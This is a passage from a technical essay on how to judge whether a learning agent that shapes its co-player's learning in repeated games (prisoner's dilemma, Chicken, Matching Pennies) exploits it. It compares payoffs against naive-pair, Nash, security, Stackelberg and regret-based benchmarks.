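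### When naive pairs settle on mutual defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, naive pairs mostly reach the same outcome, but it is so poor that almost any treatment of the co-player looks generous by comparison. Suppose a shaper in the donation game cooperates 34% of the time after the co-player cooperates and never after it defects. Because 0.34 is just over one third, the co-player does slightly better by cooperating. A naive learner that discovers this cooperates in every round and gets 3 × 0.34 = 1.02, while the shaper gets 1 − 0.34 + 3 = 3.66. In a naive pair each would get 1, so the co-player has gained 0.02 and the shaper 2.66.

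A judge who uses this baseline will therefore miss nearly every case of extortion. A co-player can always get at least 1 by defecting in every round, so one that has learned its best reply can't end up below the baseline, however much the shaper takes. The co-player that ended with 0.10 in the experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues fell below the baseline only because it cooperated when cooperating wasn't its best reply.

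Mutual defection is usually what two isolated learners get, but a co-player that would otherwise have learned among many others might have done better.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 naive learners playing a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1. Each learner's two traits are its probabilities of cooperating after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects. At every step, each learner plays everyone in the population and then shifts both traits in the direction that most improves its average payoff.

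When every learner adjusted at the same speed, the population ended in constant defection, with payoffs near zero. When the speeds varied widely, the population ended up with generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. By Wolfe and Plotkin's payoff formula, two players with this strategy cooperate in about 998 rounds out of 1,000 and get almost the full 0.5 each.

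Cooperation spreads because of the slow learners. At first all the learners become less forgiving, because many of their partners don't reward cooperation. Fast learners also lose much of their willingness to return cooperation during this phase, while slow learners keep theirs because they have barely changed. Once forgiveness has almost vanished, enough reciprocators remain for cooperation to earn a higher payoff on average, and the rest of the population learns to reciprocate too. As in the donation game, cooperating with a single partner earns more than defecting only if the partner is sufficiently more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, but here the difference in probability must exceed one half instead of one third.

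This result gives a higher baseline for judging a shaper. In the opening example, the extortioner's co-player gets 1.8 a round, against 1 in a naive pair. If the co-player would otherwise have learned in a population like this one, and the result carries over to the donation game, it would have got nearly 3. Its 1.8 would then count as a loss of about 1.2 a round instead of a gain of 0.8.

The lower threshold in the donation game should make cooperation easier to reach, but the simulations differ considerably from most shaping experiments. The learners calculate exactly which direction improves their payoff, instead of estimating it from noisy matches, and they react only to the partner's last move. The result also requires large enough variation in learning speed. It applies to populations and gives no reason to expect cooperation from an isolated naive pair. Wolfe and Plotkin cite earlier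 research in which two learners adapting to each other typically failed to cooperate, while a large population could succeed. The judge therefore has to ask who would have taken the shaper's place, since a trading program that deals with one counterparty may have a different baseline from one that deals with thousands.

### What to fix and what to report

The judge should choose the stand-in before seeing the shaped result, including its learning rate, its starting policy, the information it receives, and whether it is a beginner, an experienced learner or a whole population. Otherwise the judge can easily adjust the baseline until it looks right. In Matching Pennies, Garcia Segura and colleagues found that naive learners at the usual learning rate settled on predictable play, although they expected from theory an even mixture of heads and tails. They cut the learning rate to a tenth for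 all naive learners in that game, including the shaper's co-player, and then got the expected result.

This choice was reasonable, and the paper states it openly, but the baseline is no longer independent evidence of what naive learners do, since the researchers selected the setting that matched the theory. Foerster and colleagues kept the predictable play in their own Matching Pennies baseline. Their naive pairs averaged 0, as pairs of shapers did, but the naive pairs' payoffs varied far more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.37 against 0.02 for the shapers. If the stand-in's settings change the outcome, the judge should report the baseline under each setting.

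The report should give both players' payoffs in every run, or at least the share of runs that reached each outcome. When there are too many outcomes to list, the median is a useful check on the mean. In the Coin Game, the co-player's loss to Khan and colleagues' shaper is 3.6 a match by their reported mean payoffs and 1.8 by the medians. Both figures show a loss, but the typical co-player lost about half as much as the mean suggests, which matters when judging how much the shaper took.

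## Comparing with Nash and security payoffs

The naive-pair baseline depends on the settings of the stand-in. The one-shot Nash payoff and the security payoff avoid this problem, because anyone can calculate them from the payoff table without training an agent.

### Calculating the two baselines

The one-shot Nash payoff is what a player gets when each player's action in a single round is a best reply to the other's. Players may also use a mixed strategy, choosing each action with a fixed probability. The security payoff is the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. To find it, the judge works out the worst payoff from each action and each mixed strategy, then takes the highest of these.

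In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns at least 1 and cooperating can earn 0, so the security payoff is 1. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so the one-shot Nash payoff is also 1. In Matching Pennies, a player who always shows heads can lose every round, but tossing the coin guarantees an average of 0 against any opponent. It is an equilibrium for both players to toss their coins, so both baselines are 0.

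Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and gets 1 while the other goes straight and gets 3. In the third, each driver goes straight with probability 1/7. Against such a driver, swerving earns 2 × 6/7 + 1 × 1/7 and going straight earns 3 × 6/7 − 5 × 1/7. Both come to about 1.86, so neither driver has a reason to change. The security payoff is 1, because a driver who always swerves gets at least that, and any chance of going straight risks a crash. The Stag Hunt also has three equilibria, two pure and one mixed.

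| Game | One-shot Nash payoffs for the co-player | Security payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 |
| Matching Pennies | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1, 1.86 or 3 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 1, 2 or 4 | 1 |

A Nash payoff is never below the security payoff, since a player who was getting less could switch to its safe action. But the Nash payoff can be much higher, and in Chicken, whether the co-player counts as exploited depends on which equilibrium is used as the baseline. The co-player that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained against a shaper got 1.01 a round. Compared with the two equilibria that naive pairs reach, it lost either nothing or about 2 a round, and compared with the mixed equilibrium, it lost about 0.85.

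For a game with a payoff table, the security payoff is also easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can quickly find a Nash equilibrium in every large two-player game. The security payoff comes from a linear program, which can be solved quickly even for large tables. When there is no table, as in the Coin Game, the judge has to estimate the security payoff by training an agent whose only goal is to lower the co-player's score. A better-trained adversary might lower that estimate.

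### The folk theorem

So far "equilibrium" has meant an equilibrium of a single round. A repeated game has many more equilibria, because players can make their later moves depend on earlier ones. Under the folk theorem, if the players care enough about the future and no round is known to be the last, an equilibrium can produce any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than its security payoff. A pair is feasible if some mixture of the outcomes in the table produces it.

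In the proof, the players follow a schedule that produces the chosen payoffs, under the threat that if one departs from it, the other will hold that player to its security payoff from then on. The payoffs in the opening example, 3.4 for the shaper and 1.8 for the co-player, result when the co-player always cooperates and the shaper cooperates in three rounds out of five. If the co-player defects, it gains 1 in that round but then gets 1 in every later round instead of an average of 1.8, so it loses more than it gained if the game lasts long enough. The same threat keeps the shaper to its schedule, since its average payoff would drop from 3.4 to 1.

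The same argument supports equilibrium payoffs of 3 each, or 3.66 for the shaper and 1.02 for the co-player, and mutual defection is an equilibrium as well. Showing that an outcome is an equilibrium of the repeated game therefore does almost nothing to justify it. Anyone who uses "the Nash payoff" as a baseline should mean the one-shot payoff or name the equilibrium. The theorem also depends on the game having no known end. If both players know which round of the prisoner's dilemma is the last, they will defect in it, so a threat about that round can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

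Comparing with the one-shot payoff can also misleadingly suggest cooperation when the gain comes from somebody outside the game. Hartline describes two sellers who both keep their prices high, although each would earn more in a single round by cutting its price. Both do better than their one-shot Nash payoffs because their customers pay more.

### What the security payoff can show

An outcome is individually rational for a player if it gives the player at least its security payoff. A co-player that ends below its security payoff has a strong complaint, because it could have done better whatever the shaper did. The advocate therefore can't reply that the alternative was unrealistic. The co-player that got 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma is in this position.

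Even so, a payoff below the floor doesn't prove that the shaper caused the loss. Two naive drivers who crash a few times before one learns to swerve are both below their floor for a while, though neither is shaping the other. The co-player may also not have known which action was safe, since learners usually start without knowing the payoffs. And in a game with random moves, a small shortfall can be luck. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that one naive learner in Matching Pennies averaged −0.03 against another, with a margin of error of ±0.09.

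The test does not distinguish fair from unfair outcomes above the floor. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extortioner passes when it keeps 3.66 and leaves its co-player 1.02. A shaper that plays tit-for-tat also passes, and both players end with 3. The Chicken shaper passes even though its co-player gets 1.01, just above the 1 that is the lowest payoff anyone could force on a driver who replies sensibly.

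### Why a no-regret learner keeps to the floor

Some learners can't end up much below their security payoff, however cleverly the shaper plays. A no-regret learner is one whose average payoff ends up at least as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. Hartline defines the regret per round after *n* rounds as the gap between two averages:

$$R_n = \max_a \bar{u}_n(a) - \bar{u}_n$$

Here $\bar{u}_n(a)$ is the average payoff that action *a* would have earned over the *n* rounds if the other player's moves had stayed the same, and $\bar{u}_n$ is the average payoff the learner actually got. The learner has no regret if $R_n$ shrinks to zero or below as *n* grows, whatever the other player does.

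The argument that such a learner keeps to its floor takes four steps.

1. Count how often the shaper chose each of its actions. A fixed action of the co-player earns the same total whatever order the shaper's moves came in, so its average is what it would earn against a shaper that randomised with those frequencies.
2. The co-player's safest mix earns at least its security payoff *v* against every action of the shaper, and therefore against any mix of them.
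3. What the safest mix earns is a weighted average of what its single actions earn. An average can't be larger than its largest term, so at least one single action earns *v* or more against the shaper's observed frequencies.
4. The learner's average falls short of the best single action's by $R_n$, so it is at least $v - R_n$, and the shortfall disappears as $R_n$ does.

Suppose the co-player in Matching Pennies wins when the coins match, and the shaper has shown heads in 70 per cent of rounds. The co-player would have averaged 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round by always showing heads. The co-player's best fixed choice earns least when the shaper shows each side half the time, and then both choices earn 0. A co-player with a regret of 0.02 a round therefore averages at least −0.02.

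In a long episode, a no-regret learner passes the floor test automatically because of its learning rule, so passing is not evidence of how the shaper treated it.

In a short episode the guarantee can be weak. Hartline bounds the regret of exponential weights, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely the more that action would have earned so far. With *k* actions and payoffs between 0 and *h*, its regret per round over *n* rounds is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$. In the prisoner's dilemma, *h* is 4 and *k* is 2, so the learner's average payoff is at least about 0.93 after 10,000 rounds, but the bound guarantees only 0.33 after 100. A learner that sees only the payoff of the action it took has a weaker bound, which guarantees about 0.88 after 10,000 rounds and nothing after 100.

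### Learners without the guarantee

Some sensible-looking learning rules lack the guarantee altogether. For example, a learner that always plays the action with the best total so far uses no randomness, so a shaper can predict every move. Hartline shows that this learner can earn 0 in a game where either fixed action would have earned about half the maximum, and that any learner without randomness has the same weakness. In Matching Pennies, such a learner can lose every round.

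The naive learners in most shaping experiments have no guarantee either. A learner may keep a numerical preference for defecting over cooperating and convert it into a probability, as neural networks usually do. In each round, exponential weights raises that preference in proportion to the payoff gap between the two actions, while plain gradient ascent first multiplies the gap by the probability of cooperating and the probability of defecting. If the learner defects once in 400 rounds, the product of these probabilities is about 1/400, so gradient ascent corrects the learner's mistake about 400 times more slowly than exponential weights. A shaper can therefore reward cooperation until defecting is rare, then stop rewarding it and exploit the learner for a long time before it recovers.

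A gradient learner is still a no-regret learner if it takes suitably small steps on the probabilities themselves. The judge therefore needs to know which quantity the learner adjusts, as well as whether it follows a gradient.

The protection can greatly reduce the learner's payoff. In the donation game, cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 1 if the other player's moves stay the same, so the regret per round equals the share of rounds in which the learner cooperated. A learner with no regret about its single moves must eventually defect almost always, even against tit-for-tat, where it could have earned 3 a round by cooperating. This kind of regret is therefore a poor measure of the best achievable payoff when the other player reacts.

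A learner that instead chooses a policy for each match, and has no regret over policies, can learn that cooperating with tit-for-tat earns more than defecting. Its payoff floor is still 1 because "always defect" is one of its policies, but an extortioner can now teach it to cooperate for a payoff of 1.02.

### What a shaper can gain from committing first

The floor limits how much the co-player can lose, which is separate from how much the shaper can gain. The shaper's gain is usually measured against the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by publicly committing to an action or a mix of actions before the other player chooses a best reply, assuming the other player breaks ties in the committed player's favor. This value can be computed quickly for a given payoff table, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes.

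A driver in Chicken who commits to going straight makes the other swerve and gets 3. Committing to the stag earns 4 in the Stag Hunt. The best commitment earns 0 in Matching Pennies and 1 in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because there the other player defects whatever the first has committed to.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a shaper can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value, on average, against any no-regret learner. The shaper plays its Stackelberg mixed strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. Every other reply then earns the learner less, so a no-regret learner can choose the others only rarely. The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some alternative always equals or beats. This assumption fails in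 the single-round prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating is such an action, but the shaper can still get its Stackelberg value of 1 there by defecting.

The extortioner does the same thing on a larger scale. If we treat a long match as one move and a policy as the choice, the shaper that left its co-player 1.02 made nearly the best commitment available. It would get almost 3.67 by returning cooperation just over a third of the time. It can't get more, because the co-player would then get less than 1 and would do better by always defecting. In this larger game, the shaper therefore approaches its Stackelberg value through the harshest extortion, which leaves the co-player almost exactly at its security payoff.

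The shapers of Garcia Segura and colleagues got about the Stackelberg value in Chicken (2.98) and the Stag Hunt (3.96). In Matching Pennies, their shaper got 0.99, where the value is 0. In the prisoner's dilemma it got 3.96, which is above even the 3.67 and, as they point out, more than any extortion or tit-for-tat strategy could earn. It could earn that much only because its co-player was not replying well.

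### When no-regret learners concede more

Deng and colleagues found that a shaper can't average more than its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions, if the learner has no swap regret, or if the payoffs always add up to the same total, as in Matching Pennies. Having no swap regret is a stricter requirement than having no regret. For each of its actions, the learner must do about as well as if it had replaced that action with any other one every time it used it.

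When none of these conditions holds, common algorithms can concede much more. Deng and colleagues prove this with the game below, shown here with a small payoff set to 0.01. The shaper chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper's Stackelberg value is 0. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with Middle and the shaper gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0.

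Now suppose the learner mostly plays whichever action would have earned it the most so far, as exponential weights does. The shaper plays Top for 5,000 rounds, and the learner settles on Left. After those rounds, the running totals are 50 for Left, −5,000 for Middle and 0 for Right. The shaper then plays Bottom for 5,000 rounds. After 50 of them, Left's total has fallen to 0 and the learner moves to Right. Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but its total is so low that it only catches up at the very end. The shaper collects 2 in each of about 4,950 rounds, an average of 0.99 per round over all 10,000.

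The learner's total is about 0, which is its floor. No single action would have done better over the whole 10,000 rounds, so it has no regret in the ordinary sense. It would also have got 0 if the shaper had committed to its best mix, so the shaper's gain left the learner no worse off than at its floor or in the Stackelberg outcome. But if the learner had played Middle whenever it played Right, it would have earned about half a unit more per round, and the shaper would have lost 2 in those rounds instead of winning 2. A learner with no swap regret would have detected this, because it keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it played Right, and Middle has the higher payoff on that record almost immediately.

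A learner that meets the stricter requirement in the long run may still let the shaper gain a lot before then. Hartline gives an example in which one reply earns the learner 0.01 more than another, while the shaper gets 1 if the learner picks the worse reply and 0 if it picks the better one. The shaper's Stackelberg value is 0. A learner that picks the worse reply half the time loses only 0.005 a round on average, but the shaper gains 0.5, so the learner's loss is a poor guide to the shaper's gain.

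These results are for one shaper and one learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that a shaper facing two learners may get less than its Stackelberg value, because the learners can settle into a pattern between themselves that is bad for the shaper. Each learner is still guaranteed its floor, because the four-step argument works for any number of opponents if we treat them as one.

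### Small averages and large totals

The guarantee for no-regret learners concerns averages, and a learner's average loss can shrink toward zero while its total loss keeps growing. For example, suppose a learner's total loss grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If it has lost 100 units after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, it will have lost 1,000 units after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

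This matters most in zero-sum games, where the shaper gains exactly what the co-player loses. In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) studied how much a shaper can take from a learner that uses follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of no-regret rules that includes exponential weights. The learner favours the actions with the highest total payoffs, with a penalty for favouring them too strongly. The step size, *η*, sets how strongly it reacts to those totals. Over *T* rounds, the shaper can't get more than *T* times its security payoff plus the learner's total regret. They found that a shaper can take nearly all of this, up to a constant factor, in one of two ways.

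The first way requires no steering. The shaper plays its safest mixed strategy throughout and gains while the learner is still learning which replies are bad. The total gain is proportional to the number of bad replies divided by *η*, so a more cautious learner, with a smaller *η*, loses more. In Matching Pennies the gain is zero, because heads and tails are equally good replies to the shaper's 50/50 mix.

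The second way is to keep the learner's strategy changing, as an example in Matching Pennies shows. Suppose the learner uses exponential weights with a step size of 0.02, and the shaper wins when the coins match. In the first round, the learner is equally likely to show either side, so the shaper shows heads and breaks even on average. Tails would have earned the learner 2 units more than heads against that move, so in the second round it shows tails with a probability of 51 per cent. The shaper also shows tails and gains 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 on average. The learner's totals for heads and tails are now equal again, so it returns to even odds and the shaper can repeat the same two moves. Over 10,000 rounds, the shaper gains an average of 100 units from the 5,000 pairs.

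The gain from alternating is proportional to *ηT*, so a learner that reacts less strongly loses less this way, but it loses more to the first method in games that have bad replies. The learner does best when *η* is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, which balances the two losses and makes their total of order $\sqrt{T}$.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis make several assumptions that favour the shaper. The shaper knows the payoffs and the learner's rule, and in the main analysis the learner sees what every action would have earned. The learner's step size *η* is constant during play and smaller in longer games, but *ηT* must still grow. Alternating also requires that at least two of the learner's best replies to the shaper's safest mix perform differently against some action in that mix. For games with random payoffs, they prove that the method works with a probability of at least 99 per cent when each player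 has ten actions, but this lower bound falls to 59 per cent when each has three. The gain they can guarantee in such games is also extremely small, so the theorem establishes how the loss grows but not how large it is in a typical game.

Real learners often work from noisy estimates and reduce their step size over time. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, ask whether noise and shrinking steps protect a learner from a shaper. They assume that the step size never increases and shrinks more slowly than 1/*t*, where *t* is the round number, and that the noise in the learner's totals grows more slowly than *t*. The errors may be correlated over time, and the shaper never sees them. Under further conditions on how quickly the learner drops bad replies and how rare large errors are, a shaper that plays one fixed strategy can gain only a bounded total, however long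 the game lasts.

A shaper that keeps adjusting can still increase its total gain without limit. When the learner's step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, alternating again gives the shaper a total gain of order $\sqrt{T}$, as long as the learner keeps responding to small changes. In Matching Pennies without noise, an exponential-weights learner with a step size of exactly $1/\sqrt{t}$ loses about 99 units over 10,000 rounds, almost the same as it loses with a constant step size of 0.02.

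A third method exploits the strategy the learner settles on. Suppose a goalkeeper's safest plan is to dive left 60 per cent of the time, but both dives have done equally well against a particular kicker. If the noise is small, the learning rule leaves him diving each way half the time, and the kicker can profit by shooting left slightly more often. She has to do this sparingly, because each extra shot to the left teaches him to dive that way more often. If the learner's average response can be exploited like this, and its step size doesn't shrink too abruptly, a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ again gives a total gain of order $\sqrt{T}$.

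Noise can still limit what a shaper gains. If errors accumulate from round to round and the step size shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$, the learner ends up playing one action almost every time and barely responds to small changes. In Matching Pennies, a shaper that plans its moves in advance can then take only on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ in total, less than it could take from a learner without noise.

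Whether these losses count against the shaper depends partly on how it gained from them. Any opponent playing the fixed safe mix would have made the same gain, so that loss comes from the learner still learning the game. The gain from alternating goes only to a player that anticipates the learner's next adjustment. An average of −0.01 doesn't distinguish the two cases, and in both the learner appears to have kept to its floor. The judge should therefore report the total shortfall and the number of rounds alongside the average. A loss of 100 units may be negligible to one co-player, but a shaper that plays the same game with a million co-players would gain 100 million.

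## Comparing with the best the co-player could have got

A co-player can get more than its security payoff, and more than it would have got in a naive pair, and still miss a much better outcome. To measure that loss, the judge needs to know the best payoff the co-player could have got. That payoff depends on what the judge allows to change, which could be the co-player's own behaviour, the shaper's behaviour, or the co-player's ability to shape in return.

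### Five meanings of "best achievable"

In the donation game, a player's payoff per round is 1, minus its own cooperation rate, plus three times the other player's. The co-player can therefore get at most 4, when it always defects and the shaper always cooperates. The shaper then gets 0, although it could guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so a self-interested shaper would not keep cooperating.

A more realistic maximum requires that the shaper get at least its security payoff. The shaper cooperates in every round, which lowers its payoff by 1, and the co-player offsets this by cooperating in one round out of three, which gives the shaper 3 × 1/3 = 1 on average. The co-player then averages 1 − 1/3 + 3, or about 3.67. With the roles reversed, the harshest extortioner's own payoff approaches the same figure. If the shaper must also do at least as well as the co-player, the most the co-player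 can get is 3, from mutual cooperation.

All of these figures assume that the shaper could have behaved differently. If the shaper's strategy is taken as given, the benchmark is what the best reply to it would have earned, which is 1 against a shaper that always defects and 3 against tit-for-tat. Another option is a peer benchmark, which is what the co-player would have got if it had been a shaper too. This is about 3 if two shapers learn to reciprocate, but 1 if they settle on mutual defection.

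The table applies each meaning to the co-player in the opening example, which got 1.8.

| Meaning of "best achievable" | Payoff | Co-player's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The most the game allows | 4 | 2.2 |
| The most that leaves the shaper its security payoff | 3.67 | 1.87 |
| Mutual cooperation | 3 | 1.2 |
| Best reply to the shaper's strategy | 1.8 | 0 |
| Peer benchmark, if the two shapers reciprocate | 3 | 1.2 |

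### Why the best reply to extortion earns 1.8

The extortioner cooperates with probability 0.6 after the co-player cooperates and never after it defects. If the co-player cooperates in a fraction *y* of rounds, the shaper cooperates in 0.6*y* of them over a long match. The payoffs are then:

- shaper: 1 − 0.6*y* + 3*y* = 1 + 2.4*y*
- co-player: 1 − *y* + 3 × 0.6*y* = 1 + 0.8*y*

Both payoffs rise with *y*, so the co-player does best by cooperating every time, which gives the shaper 3.4 and the co-player 1.8. The co-player has made no mistake, but it still gets 1.2 less than it would from mutual cooperation.

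A cleverer co-player couldn't do better against this strategy, because the co-player's payoff depends only on how often it cooperates, not on when. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proves more generally that remembering more of the past gives a player no advantage over an opponent that remembers only the previous round.

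Press and Dyson also simulated a learner that improved its own payoff in small steps against a harsher extortioner, in a prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 5. The learner ended with 1.59 and the extortioner with 3.94 in all ten runs they plotted, although the learner took a different route each time. They did not prove that every route ends at these payoffs.

### Extortion and generosity

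Whatever the co-player does, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection, 2.4*y*, is three times the co-player's gain, 0.8*y*. Press and Dyson discovered a class of strategies that fix a linear relation between the two players' payoffs in this way, which they call zero-determinant strategies. The name comes from their proof, in which they write any weighted sum of the two payoffs as a fraction whose numerator is a determinant. One column of that determinant depends only on the shaper's strategy, and another only on the payoffs and the chosen weights. If the shaper makes the two columns match, the determinant is zero, and so is the weighted sum, whatever the co-player does.

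An extortionate strategy makes the shaper's gain over mutual defection a chosen multiple of the co-player's, and many strategies can enforce the same multiple. By Press and Dyson's formula, a shaper can enforce a factor of 3 by cooperating 80 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 50 per cent after the co-player alone defected, 30 per cent after the shaper alone defected, and never after mutual defection. Against a co-player that always cooperates, this shaper averages 3.4 a round and the co-player 1.8. A judge who looked only at how the shaper responds to defection could easily mistake it for a forgiving partner, because it forgives half the defections it suffers while cooperating.

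A shaper that always returns cooperation and forgives half of all defections cooperates in a fraction 0.5 + 0.5*y* of rounds, so it gets 0.5 + 2.5*y* and the co-player gets 2.5 + 0.5*y*. If the co-player always cooperates, both get 3. Otherwise the shaper falls short of 3 by 2.5(1 − *y*) and the co-player by 0.5(1 − *y*), so the shaper's shortfall is five times as large.

| Co-player cooperates | Extortioner, co-player | Generous shaper, co-player |
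|---|---|---|
| Never | 1, 1 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| Half the time | 2.2, 1.4 | 1.75, 2.75 |
| Always | 3.4, 1.8 | 3, 3 |

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe both kinds of strategy with one equation. If $u_s$ is the shaper's payoff and $u_c$ the co-player's, a zero-determinant strategy enforces

$$u_c - \kappa = \chi\,(u_s - \kappa)$$

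Here *κ* is the payoff both players get if neither comes out ahead, and *χ* sets how they divide any departure from it. The extortioner above has *κ* = 1, the payoff from mutual defection, and *χ* = 1/3. The generous shaper has *κ* = 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and *χ* = 1/5. In both cases *χ* is positive and below 1, so the shaper takes the larger share of any departure. Under extortion the departures are gains over 1, while under generosity they are losses from 3 because the two payoffs can't total more than 6.

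Both strategies make full cooperation the co-player's best reply, so inducing cooperation does not distinguish a generous shaper from an extortionate one. The extortioner even gives the stronger incentive, since switching from constant defection to constant cooperation raises the co-player's payoff by 0.8 against the extortioner and by 0.5 against the generous shaper. The strategies differ in how much the co-player gets from its best reply.

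### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Ordinary regret is a poor measure of the co-player's missed opportunity because it ignores how the shaper would have reacted to different moves.

A co-player that cooperates with a tit-for-tat shaper for 100 rounds gets 300. Its ordinary regret is still 1 a round, because defecting against the shaper's recorded moves would have earned 400. If the co-player had actually defected every round, the shaper would have defected from the second round on, and the co-player would have got 4 + 99 = 103.

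Policy regret corrects this by including the other player's reaction. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, define it as the gap between what the best fixed action would have earned, if the player had used it from the start, and what the player actually earned. Per round, this is

$$P_n = \max_a \bar{w}_n(a) - \bar{u}_n$$

where $\bar{w}_n(a)$ is the average payoff from always playing *a* while the other player responds to it, and $\bar{u}_n$ is the average payoff the player actually got. With tit-for-tat, the best fixed action is to cooperate, which is what the co-player did, so its policy regret is zero.

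A more demanding comparison lets the alternative strategy change from round to round. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) works through this case for two tit-for-tat players. In the donation game, defecting gains the co-player 1 immediately but reduces its payoff by 3 in the next round, so the co-player benefits from defecting only in the last round. Its total regret is therefore 1 however long the match lasts, while its ordinary regret grows by 1 every round.

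In some cases, no player can keep both measures low. Arora and colleagues give an example in which a player's payoff depends on its own last three actions. It earns 1/2 for repeating an action it took in both of the previous rounds, 1 for switching after two identical actions, and 0 if the previous two actions differed. A player that never switches has an ordinary regret of 1/2 a round, because switching would have earned 1 in any single round. But the player earns 0 in the round after every switch, so no pattern of switching averages more than 1/2 a round.

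Arora and colleagues also show that low ordinary regret means low policy regret if both players use no-regret algorithms, such as exponential weights, that barely change their behaviour in response to a few recent moves. Tit-for-tat's next move depends entirely on the co-player's last one, so a judge can't rely on this result when the shaper reciprocates.

The next table applies both measures to three co-players. The third is the one Garcia Segura and colleagues trained in the prisoner's dilemma, measured against the shaper's final policy.

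| Shaper | Co-player's payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret | Shortfall from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Extortioner | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Trained shaper | 0.10 | over 0.99 | at least 0.90 | 2.90 |

Policy regret shows that the third co-player replied badly, since it could have got at least 1 by always defecting. But neither kind of regret distinguishes the tit-for-tat shaper from the extortioner. Both measures take the shaper's strategy as given, and the extortioner's strategy is the reason its co-player loses out.

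### When the shaper would have changed too

The best reply to the extortioner earns 1.8 per round only if the extortioner never changes its strategy. Press and Dyson compare the case where it might change to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. A co-player that refuses by always defecting lowers its own payoff from 1.8 to 1 per round and the shaper's from 3.4 to 1. If the shaper gives in and switches to tit-for-tat, the co-player gets 3 per round from then on. A co-player that refuses for 100 rounds loses 80 in total, which it recovers in about 67 rounds of mutual cooperation. If the shaper never revises its strategy, the refusal achieves nothing.

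The Cooperative AI Foundation describes human players who sometimes accept losses to punish an extortioner, but reports no such behaviour in the learners that Lu and colleagues trained with their shaper, except possibly when two shapers met. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs using extortionate or generous strategies. When the sessions were long and the players knew they faced a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. The players may have seen little point in punishing a program that would not give in.

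Policy regret can also cover a shaper that adapts between matches. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers an adversary whose policy in each match depends on the learner's last few policies. If the learner repeats one policy for long enough, the adversary settles on a response to it. Policy regret compares the learner's payoff with what the best single policy would have earned against the adversary's settled response to it.

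Under this definition, the co-player's best achievable payoff depends on how the shaper would have responded. Against a shaper that plays the same extortionate strategy in every match, it is 1.8. Against one that always plays the best reply to the co-player's last policy, it is almost 3.67, because the co-player could have extorted the shaper by cooperating after just over a third of its cooperative moves and never after a defection. The recorded payoffs can't show which kind of shaper the co-player faced, so the judge has to run the shaper against policies the co-player never tried.

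Even then, a payoff that looks achievable in hindsight may have been impossible to find at the time. Liu and colleagues construct a partner that rewards whichever first move the co-player is less likely to make. If the co-player makes that move, the partner cooperates for the rest of the game, and otherwise it defects for the rest of the game. Whatever the co-player does, it has at least an even chance of facing permanent defection, so with the same payoffs as the donation game here, it can't expect to average more than 2.5. Always playing the rewarded action would have earned it at least 3.

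*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) addresses a similar problem, in which a player doesn't initially know its partner's strategy and compares itself with the best strategy it could have followed from the start. Liu and colleagues show that a learner can in principle keep its regret low if its partner's reactions to old events fade quickly and the strategies in the comparison change only slowly over time. When a partner's early reactions are permanent, a large regret doesn't mean the co-player learned badly.

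### The peer benchmark

An extortioner does better than its co-player in a symmetric game because only the extortioner can shape the other's learning. The peer benchmark removes that difference by having the co-player learn with the same foresight as the shaper, while keeping its own payoffs and position in the game.

Press and Dyson suggest that two players who both knew about zero-determinant strategies might agree to fix each other's payoffs at the mutual-cooperation level. In the donation game, a player does this by always cooperating after the other cooperates and cooperating two times in three after the other defects. The other player then gets 3 whatever it does, so neither gains by defecting, and each can punish the other by changing strategy.

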